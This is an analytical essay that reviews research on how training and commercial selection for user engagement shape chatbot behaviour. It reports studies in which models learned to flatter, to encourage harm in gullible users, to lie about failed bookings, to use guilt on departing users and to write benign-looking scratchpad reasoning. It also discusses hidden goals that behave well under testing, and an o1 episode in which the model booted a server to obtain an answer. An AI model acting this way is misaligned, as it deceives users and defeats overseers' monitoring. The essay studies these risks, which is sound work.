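Topic and voice are features of how people use a chatbot, while commercial selection acts mainly on the chatbot's manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to varying that manner, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They gave people versions of one model that differed in how relationship-seeking their behavior was.

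They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's answers in a particular direction. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of answers to the same message. One answer in each pair was relationship-seeking, meaning that it contained jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience or signs of personal interest in the user, and the other was formal and impersonal. They then searched for the vector *v* that made the relationship-seeking answer more likely when added and less likely when subtracted.

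The strength of the push is a number, *λ*, that multiplies the vector:

steered activations = ordinary activations + *λv*

At *λ* = 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Researchers can set *λ* to any value in between. They steered the model this way instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated tests, asking a model to change its manner partway through a conversation moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

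Just over 2,000 British adults, representative of the population in age, sex and ethnicity, took part in the main trial. Each talked to one of five versions (*λ* of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

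The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Scores are out of 100 unless marked.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
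| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People liked the warm versions more and became more attached to them, but did not find them more useful. Over four weeks, warmth had little effect on the average person's emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations) or social health (−0.02 to +0.10). It improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

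The warm versions' advantage in engagingness also shrank, from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued at the same rate, the gap would close after about eleven more sessions, but they may well level off before that. A developer who trains on first impressions, as most do, will see nearly three times the benefit that people report after a month.

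Ratings peaked when warmth was set to a *λ* of about 0.5 and dropped at 1, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. This supports the assumption in the worked example at the start that selection for an engaging trait would eventually stop. It also suggests that the stopping point would be a bad one, because attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship peaked at 0.5 too. A company that raised warmth until ratings stopped improving would end up at roughly the level that makes people most attached.

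Commercial models were not far from that dose, a *λ* of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking and found that scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a *λ* of 0.28. In another of their tests, raising *λ* by one unit raised scores on a similar scale by about 2.4 points. The gap between 0.28 and 0.5 was therefore about half a point, or six or seven months of the trend. This estimate is rough, because the tests differed and developers may have changed their approach since.

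Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he has stopped enjoying. Over the trial, participants liked the warm versions less but grew sadder at the end of each week's conversations. Early excitement also fades in a friendship, but friends usually come to feel better understood. In the trial, participants' feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones.

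The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more is the weaker part of this finding. Sadness increased among users of every version, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People are often a little sad when a daily activity ends. The increase was steeper for the warm versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent stayed. People were twice as likely to stay after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two studies. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but the coldest version also drew many, so the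 warm versions together did not differ significantly from the cold ones.

Averages can hide a vulnerable minority, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness rose or fell:

| Over the month | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat falling liking combined with rising sadness as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When they compared warm versions discussing emotions with cold ones discussing politics, it was one more for every 11. But the classification uses only the direction of change, so it counts someone whose ratings shifted by a point the same as someone who found it very hard to stop. Probably far fewer than 23% of the participants were dependent in the sense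 used here.

People assigned to discuss emotional topics with the AI initially liked it 3.9 points more than those assigned to debate policy, and relied on it more as the month went on. But their emotional health at the end was slightly worse than the policy group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session study suggests that the policy group benefited, rather than that the emotional group was harmed, but that comparison was not randomised.

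The researchers paid people to talk every day, so the trial could not show whether warmth makes people talk more when they are free to stop, which is an important question for commercial selection. The warm and deliberately cold versions also differed much more than one release does from the next. The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. As *λ* went from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, so part of what people liked may have been flattery. Selection by a company would probably also produce warmth and flattery together.

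### Flattery and farewells

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines flattery on its own. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

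This is the clearest experimental case of approval rising while welfare falls, and the other person in the quarrel bears part of the loss. It is less clear evidence of dependence, despite the title. Any good product would make people willing to use it again after one conversation, and nobody in the experiments had to try to stop. The researchers also measured intentions to apologise or make amends, but did not check whether people did so. Vecchione and colleagues cite later work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to showing that chatbots displace human contact. In that work, sustained exposure to sycophantic AI was associated with less satisfaction in dealing with people and a shift away from friends and family as preferred sources of advice.

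*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. Meta's heart-trained chatbot had learned to say goodbye too soon, but many companion apps try to keep the user talking. De Freitas and colleagues collected the replies of six popular apps to 1,200 farewells. Around two in five replies used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or acting as if they could not leave. One app, aimed at wellness, used none of these tactics, so a companion built on a language model does not have to use them.

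In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was presumably small, since most people send little after a goodbye. People sent the extra messages out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that measured messages would keep them, while one that measured retention might not. The audit cannot show why the apps behaved this way. They may have been trained on engagement, or their models may have been imitating clingy characters in romantic fiction.

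### Trials with null or better results

Not every experiment finds that companion chatbots are hard to stop using. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After the study stopped asking them to do so, 62% of the word-game players continued for a time, compared with 22% of the chatbot users. By the follow-up survey, 6 of the 65 chatbot users who responded were still talking to it, compared with about 26 of the 65 word-game players. Daily contact was not enough to form a habit in people who had not sought out a companion. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who choose one because they are lonely.

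Some chatbots that people like also help them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained fall in distress after a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a break-up. When asked whether they would recommend the app, the chatbot's users gave it 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 in a control group whose app contained only surveys. A chatbot that works in one session has little chance to make users dependent, but it is also of little value to a company that relies on return visits.

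*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week trial of a coaching chatbot for physical exercise, suggests that empathy might improve retention without improving much else. Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last talked to a version without empathy, six to the standard version, and three to the most empathetic one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Users trusted the most empathetic version more, but if anything they found it slightly less helpful for stress.

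### Use and welfare side by side

The following table includes the comparisons in which researchers measured both how people took to a chatbot and something about how they fared.

| Study and comparison | Use or liking | Welfare | Did they move together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues: heavier against lighter users (not randomised) | More use | Worse outcomes | No, but the cause is unknown |
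| Shi and colleagues: personal against non-personal topics, same trial | Greater preference for AI on personal issues | No significant effect on loneliness or socialising | No change in welfare detected |
| Kirk and colleagues: warm against cold versions | Higher liking, fading over the month; more attachment | No measurable change in health | No |
| Kirk and colleagues: emotional against political topics | Higher liking at first; more reliance | Slightly worse emotional health | No |
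| Cheng and colleagues: sycophantic against non-sycophantic answers | Higher ratings, more willingness to return | Less willingness to repair a conflict | No, they moved in opposite directions |
| De Freitas and colleagues: manipulative against neutral farewells | More messages after goodbye, but more intention to quit | Anger and a sense of manipulation | Not for messages; partly for intention to return |
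| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*: chatbot against survey-only app | More willingness to recommend it | Less distress | Yes |
| *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*: more against less empathy | Fewer dropouts, possibly by chance | Slightly less stress relief, a weak result | Too small to tell |

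## Whether rewarded behaviour would become a goal

Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by adding a vector to its activations, and people became more attached to it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the chatbot was trying to win anyone's attachment, and the warmth would have disappeared if the researchers had removed the vector. Training changes a model more deeply, and the argument's third premise is that enough training or selection for engagement turns rewarded habits into a goal.

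### Four things selection could leave behind

Suppose a company has trained and selected a chatbot for engagement over several years. It could end up with any of the following:

- A surface habit. The chatbot flatters people and ends its answers with a question because training rewarded those phrases in similar conversations.
- A conversational drive. It steers towards approval, or towards more talk, and varies its methods to suit the person. Nothing beyond the current conversation affects what it does.
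- A retention goal. It steers towards having attached or paying users next month, and it plans for this across conversations.
- A hidden goal. It steers towards something unrelated to users, and pleases them because companies release popular models and replace unpopular ones.

In an ordinary chat these would look much the same. They should come apart in situations that training did not cover:

| What selection left | A user wants to cancel | A rival product suits the user better | No user is present |
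| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface habit | Adds a compliment or a closing question, then cancels | Names the rival if asked, in the usual flattering tone | Does the task, perhaps with stray compliments in its report |
| Conversational drive | Stalls only if stalling seems likely to win approval or another message | Gives whichever answer this user seems to want | Has nothing to steer towards, unless an automatic grader supplies approval |
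| Retention goal | Looks for a way to keep the customer, and tries another if that fails | Plays down the rival, even if the user would welcome the advice | May prepare for later, for instance by working out who is likely to leave |
| Hidden goal | Does whatever it expects its developers to favour | Does the same, and has no stake in the sale once its own deployment is safe | Pursues the hidden goal if it expects nobody to check |

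A conversational drive could serve a departing customer well, depending on which signal it is attached to. If people give a thumbs-up to quick cancellations, a chatbot that steers towards approval will cancel quickly, however much revenue the company loses, so a drive for approval is very different from a goal of revenue. A chatbot that steers towards longer conversations will stall instead.

A hidden goal would be the hardest of the four to detect, because a chatbot with one might behave perfectly whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

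For rewarded flattery to become a retention goal, training must first produce a strategy that varies with the user. That strategy must then aim at approval itself, so that it carries over to new situations, and the aim must extend beyond the conversation to return visits or revenue. The evidence is much better for the earlier steps than for the later ones.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval would produce a strategy of this kind. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Repeated deployment to real people would have been costly and, in some settings, ethically doubtful, so they used the same model to simulate the users. In one setting, Llama's ratings were not realistic enough,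 so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the ratings instead.

In each round, simulated users talked to the current model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to conversations they especially liked or disliked. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings and doesn't need comparisons between two answers, then made approved answers more likely. The updated model talked to users in the next round, and the researchers repeated this until approval stopped rising. About 128,000 opening situations fell into four settings:

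| Setting | How the simulated users gave approval | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | They wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked support for it | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | They wanted a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had worked, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
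| Action advice | They were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and rated later answers higher if they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
| Political questions | They liked agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it already agreed too readily about politics and gave some bad advice about harmful actions. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method explores only through random variation in the model's answers. Training must have amplified small differences among mostly harmless answers. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

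Very few real people would approve of a chatbot telling them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran further versions of the therapy setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the notes didn't reveal who was gullible, so it could use other differences between users.

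Even a small minority of gameable users can affect what a model learns, because pleasing them raises the average reward. As a simplified case, suppose 2 users in 100 are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98 approve only of good advice. A model that encourages everybody pleases 2 users, a model that encourages nobody pleases 98, and a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. Training can therefore add bad behaviour towards the minority without giving up any good behaviour towards the majority.

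This makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of not seeing any gameable users. On standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

### Remedies and reasoning

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. This improved the models' benchmark scores but had little effect in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. A company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

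The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. The team tried several versions, including one with a set of written principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most problematic conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

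To examine the model's reasoning, Williams and colleagues took a model trained with 10% gameable users and gave it a private scratchpad to write on before it answered, which it had not had during training. When the model was about to encourage a gameable user, it almost always justified this in the scratchpad as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Quite often it proposed deceiving people for their own benefit. It rarely wrote down a harmful motive without appealing to the user's welfare. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do.

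Such reasoning would make an engagement-seeking chatbot harder to catch, since a monitor searching the scratchpad for selfish motives would find kind ones. But the reasoning is poor evidence of what caused the behaviour, because earlier studies have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about intent.

### How much of this was a goal

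The experiment strongly supports the claim that reward can produce a strategy that varies with the user, since a fixed phrase could not have earned approval from both gullible and independent users. However, a large set of habits, each triggered by certain cues, would still explain the result. The researchers themselves compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a response that a model gives only when a trigger is present.

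Some of the results point towards a conversational drive. Harmful behaviour learned in one situation carried over to others in the same setting, and often to different settings. If the model had learned only what to say about drugs, it should not have become worse at handling theft. A drive for approval would explain the spread, but so would a general weakening of the model's safety training, which doesn't require a drive.

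The booking setting does not establish that the model had a goal, even though another means appeared when the first was blocked. The filter operated during training, so the algorithm had many rounds in which to find and reinforce the alternative. The training process, rather than the model, may have been what adapted. A test of whether the model itself had a goal would have to stop the training, block the lie, and check whether the finished model found another way to please the customer.

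The experiment could not have produced a retention goal, because conversations lasted one or two exchanges and no reward depended on whether anybody returned. The team also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behaviour increased little compared with the shorter runs. The team attributes this to the method being too weak, and expects manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

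The evidence is also limited because the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the action-advice setting, where people enjoy the harmful thing they try, is unrealistic. They argue that their findings matter as long as a small share of real users give such feedback. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

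Meta's later experiment with heart reactions from real users had milder effects, namely premature goodbyes and a more cheerful tone. In that experiment, rewards for helpfulness and safety counteracted the reward for hearts. Han and colleagues also reported averages over large numbers of prompts, which a strategy aimed at a few users would barely change.

### The delay problem

If training did produce a drive, it might not be a drive for the outcomes companies care about, such as revenue and whether a user is still there after 30 days. A training algorithm can hardly attribute such distant outcomes to single replies.

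The effect of a single reply on subscription renewals is hard to detect. Suppose one unusually good reply raises a user's chance of renewing from 50% to 50.1%, and the chance of a thumbs-up from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect, a company would need to compare two groups of about 3.9 million users each for renewals, but only about 1,600 each for the thumbs-up. Training pools evidence from many similar replies, so it wouldn't need an experiment of that size for each one, but the effect on renewals would still be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happens in a month.

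Measuring retention can also take much longer than retraining an agent. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours. If it did so around the clock, it would have produced 144 newer versions by the time it could measure the first one's 30-day retention.

Training therefore uses signals that arrive sooner, such as hearts and thumbs. If a drive develops, it will probably be for something close to these signals, because the algorithm could link them to particular replies. A customer-service agent with a drive for approval might give refunds to everyone who asked. Customers would rate it highly, but the company that trained it would lose money.

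Williams and colleagues point out that training on short-term outcomes can reward answers that please people now and harm them later. That delay therefore makes an agent less likely to develop a goal of retaining users and more likely to flatter them.

Developers can get around the delay in several ways. One is to train a model that predicts from a finished conversation whether the user will return, as the developers of the mental-health chatbot Ash did. This gives an immediate score for a distant outcome, but the agent could then develop a drive towards whatever features raise the predicted score. Another is release selection, which compares whole versions, so developers don't need to work out which replies brought users back. Krueger and colleagues' simulation showed that an outer loop of this kind can favour long-term effects that the inner training ignores. But each A/B test provides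 so little information that release selection alone is unlikely to produce an ability to plan.

A company could also instruct an agent to keep customers instead of selecting for retention. An agent trained to follow instructions might then plan for retention from the start, even if it had never been rewarded for it. If the agent pursued retention only because it was told to, it would stop when the instruction changed.

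### What a model could learn instead of the rewarded outcome

A neural network can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) uses a maze experiment to explain why training leaves open which goal a network learns. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right of a maze. When they later moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour either goal, and something about the network made the corner easier to learn.

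A chatbot rewarded for satisfying users might learn to pursue user satisfaction, or it might learn to pursue something that often accompanies it, such as praise, long conversations, or messages that contain hearts. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of these goals would be easiest for a network to learn. Kokotajlo describes making such predictions as more an art than a science.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* lists six candidates for the goals of Agent-3, a fictional advanced AI system that automates AI research, along with two ways of mixing them. The table's middle column applies each candidate to a commercial chatbot. The percentages show how likely Kokotajlo and two colleagues thought it was, in April 2025, that each one would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. They can add up to more than 100% because several could be true at once.

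| Candidate | What it might mean for a commercial chatbot | Kokotajlo | Two colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The written rules | It follows a published rule against flattery | 25% | 5%, 40% |
| What the developers intended | It serves users well even where the rules are badly worded | 15% | 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | It takes "helpful" to mean "rated as helpful" | 70% | 40%, 50% |
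| Reward itself | It steers towards high scores, whatever earns them | 50% | 5%, 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful aims | It steers towards praise, long conversations or influence | 50% | 80%, 50% |
| Something else | It acts out a clingy companion from fiction it read in training | 50% | 90%, 50% |
| Different goals in different contexts | It obeys explicit rules and seeks approval elsewhere | 80% | 90%, 80% |
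| Several goals weighed together | It trades some honesty for some approval everywhere | 40% | 90%, 80% |

People who had thought about the question together for months put the chance that reward itself would be a prominent goal at 5%, 20% and 50%. These are personal guesses about a fictional system trained mostly on games, coding and computer tasks. Their main use here is to show how unsettled the subject is.

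One argument that a system would adopt reward as its goal is that any other goal will sometimes lead it to score lower. Training adjusts the weights each time this happens, which over time should favour a system that simply tries to score well. Kokotajlo replies that training ends after a finite number of steps, and that conflicts between reward and a close substitute may be too rare to matter. Kokotajlo also notes that most humans don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, and that developers could look for such a goal by setting a trap in which a model would actually earn reward for breaking a clear rule. For a chatbot, the trap could offer a thumbs-up for praising a dangerous plan.

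The forecasters were most confident about goals that depend on context. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a lofty mission that avoids anything blatantly contrary to the mission and otherwise maximises profit. A chatbot with such goals would process a cancellation at once if its rules plainly required it. If a user asked which product was better and the rules were vague, it would favour whichever answer had earned approval in the past, and inspectors who tested only the explicit rules would find nothing wrong.

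### The story of Mink

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known account of an AI trained for engagement in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to maximise users' engagement. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells the story, which has several versions.

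In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and wants exactly what its makers rewarded, so it cages people and makes them chat all day and say how delightful it is. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example that reality would never match, and they go on to add complications. If Mink prefers synthetic partners, it kills all humans and talks to AIs it has designed to be endlessly delighted. If strange strings of text trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, it arranges to receive those strings forever. In another version, it prefers angry partners, for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

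In training, Mink tells its makers that it wants to have good conversations with people, because saying so keeps them happy. It may still believe what it says. Astral Codex Ten compares Mink to a person who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says they want ordinary things.

The story rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and status, and who now use contraception. In Zvi Mowshowitz's more abstract version, from a review also titled *Book Review*, developers train for an outcome X and get several drives, A to E, which together happened to produce X in the training environment. If circumstances change and A stops leading to X, the system still pursues A.

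*Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, lists the obvious objection that training ought to remove a wrong want because it would be a disadvantage. The maze example partly answers this. Training had nothing to correct there, because going to the top-right corner was no disadvantage while the cheese was in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system would come to want things because, as *Book Review* quotes them, "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". A system that keeps trying other approaches when one fails will complete more tasks, so training on success favours persistence. Mowshowitz recalls that OpenAI's o1 found during a hacking exercise that the target server had never started. It then booted the server in a way that returned the answer directly.

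That argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot rated on single replies may score as well with good habits as it would by persistently pursuing a goal. But a task that takes hundreds of steps can go wrong in too many ways for fixed responses to handle. If commercial training does produce goals, they seem more likely to come from long tasks with a measured result than from thumbs-up ratings on individual answers.

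### The critics of the story

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the Mink chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research" on whether AIs trained with current methods have alien motives. By their count, about 800 words of the chapter are a fictional dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 are about Mink. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose work some people in AI safety have condemned, so they have a stake in the dispute. But their description of the chapter is easy to check, and their theoretical objection does not depend on who makes it.

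Some researchers argue that evolution is a bad model of training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain contains and nothing of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly, so it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. In their view, developers mostly get what they train for.

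The book's online material cites real cases, including the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that flattery, like the other behaviour cited there, is distinctly human and so counts against the idea of alien drives. They add that people notice such faults and correct them in the next version, as they did with cars and planes.

Collier's *More Was Possible* criticises the book for not fully explaining some of its premises. A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* objects that the book tries to show that current techniques must fail, but its arguments could at most show that they might. Readers who commented on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before anyone has data. One added that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous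 too.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training an AI agent for engagement would probably give it a goal that nobody chose and that happened to correlate with engagement during training, rather than the goal of engagement itself. The claim that commercial selection gives AI agents goals centred on engagement fits much better with Barnett and colleagues' view that developers get what they train for. On that view, developers who train for thumbs-up ratings should expect a system disposed to win them.

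On the critics' view, correction protects users. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, because it flattered everybody and people posted the results. A strategy like the one in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, which targeted only 2% of users and hardly changed the benchmark scores, might go unnoticed for much longer. Repeated correction could make matters worse if, as with the booking filter, each round removed the visible faults and left subtler ones.

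### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety, have proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to reason about an AI's motives without choosing between these views. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates the model, which treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside the network drives its behaviour. The model predicts that a pattern is most likely to influence behaviour after release if it leads to actions that make training or the company keep that pattern.

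Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something that directly leads to it, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term aim and seek selection because it will give them power to pursue that aim. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as saying agreeable things to the user, that happened to lead to selection in training.

A commercial chatbot's behaviour is selected through the company's metrics. Users give an agreeable reply a thumbs-up, training on those ratings strengthens the pattern behind the reply, and the company releases a version that people return to. A kludge would combine the surface habits and conversational drives described earlier, while a schemer would have the hidden goal. A retention goal could be part of a kludge if training had rewarded something close enough to retention. A fitness-seeker could also have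 a retention goal if it had worked out that retention decides which version the company ships.

That last possibility requires a model to know how companies choose between versions. A capable model could have learned this from public text, since OpenAI, journalists and researchers have all described the process in detail. But knowing how selection works does not by itself give a model a reason to care about being selected.

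In the idealised case, all of these patterns produce the same behaviour in training, whatever training rewards most, so that behaviour can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially thinks a flattering chatbot is 90% likely to have a surface habit, 9% likely to have a conversational drive and 1% likely to have a retention goal. Seeing another million flattering replies of the usual kind should not change those probabilities.

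Testing the chatbot in an unfamiliar situation can change how likely each explanation is. Suppose testers block all of its usual phrases and let a user try to cancel. They expect it to find a new way of obstructing the user 5% of the time if it has a habit, 30% if it has a conversational drive and 80% if it has a retention goal. If it does, the probability of a habit falls to 56%, that of a conversational drive rises to 34%, and that of a retention goal rises from 1% to 10%. A habit would still be the most likely explanation, but the company would have good reason to test further.

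A related criticism in *From personas to intentions* is that most current methods for studying a model's character describe how it behaves in familiar situations and don't seek evidence that would show which of several possible motives explains that behaviour. Training could then raise a model's scores on safety tests without changing its motives.

The behavioural selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges this large gap. Such reflection could turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than natural selection, and AI systems that remember, communicate and go on learning after release could develop in a similar way. An agent that reviewed a year of its own conversations might conclude that its purpose was to keep users.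 It might equally notice that it had been flattering people against its written rules, and stop. Training on engagement would have shaped those conversations, and perhaps how the agent reasoned about them, but no one could predict its conclusion from the engagement metric alone.

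## Agents judged by the revenue they bring in

Agents that run shops, sell goods or write software for clients work through long tasks whose results can be measured in money. If commercial training produces goals in agents, this kind of work is their most likely source. Judging agents by revenue also changes who is harmed, because a sales agent can serve the firm that runs it very well while misleading the firm's customers, whereas a chatbot that flatters people harms its own users.

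### What each way of charging rewards

Companies often make money from AI in several ways at once. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and pay-per-use access for developers. A company could also take a commission on purchases or charge for a finished piece of work.

| How the company earns | What this rewards | Where it agrees with the user's interest | Where it parts from it |
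| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Attention, especially to things people buy | Access is free, and people leave if the answers are useless | Longer chats, and more talk about shopping |
| Flat subscription | Renewal at low cost | Each extra message costs the company money, so padding doesn't pay | Attachment that keeps people paying, and cheap, shallow answers |
| Payment per unit of use | Volume | More use often means more work done | Long-winded answers and repeated attempts |
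| Commission on sales | Purchases | The user wants to buy something and the product suits | Dearer products, or a purchase where none was necessary |
| Payment for finished work | Results that the buyer accepts | The buyer can tell good work from bad | Faults the buyer can't see, and harm to outsiders |

In an invented example, a man asks an assistant why his boiler keeps losing pressure. One version of the assistant solves the problem in 3 messages and another takes 12, and each message costs the company 1 cent to produce. If ads bring in 2 cents a message, the company makes a profit of 3 cents with the fast version and 12 cents with the slow one. If the company charges him 3 cents a message, it makes 6 cents with the fast version and 24 cents with the slow one. If he pays $1 for a solved problem, the company makes 97 cents with the fast version and 88 cents with the slow one.

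Under a flat subscription, the nine extra messages cost 9 cents and bring in no immediate revenue. At $20 a month, they would pay for themselves if they raised his chance of renewing by about 0.45 percentage points, which a warmer and chattier manner might do. A subscription therefore still rewards the agent for making him attached, though not for wasting his time.

When the company earns a commission, the number of messages hardly affects its revenue. At 5%, it earns 50 cents if he buys a $10 valve and $100 if he buys a $2,000 boiler. This is probably the sharpest conflict in the table, since one bad recommendation can earn the company more than months of ordinary use.

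In many workplaces the user and the buyer are different people. An employer that pays for a coding assistant wants working software, while its programmers may want an assistant that is pleasant to use. A metric can measure how well the assistant serves one of them without measuring how well it serves the other.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

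OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has reacted to before. Someone asking about recipes, for example, may see an ad for meal kits. In the first test, if several advertisers fitted, the most relevant one came first. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model now interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs auctions and places the ads.

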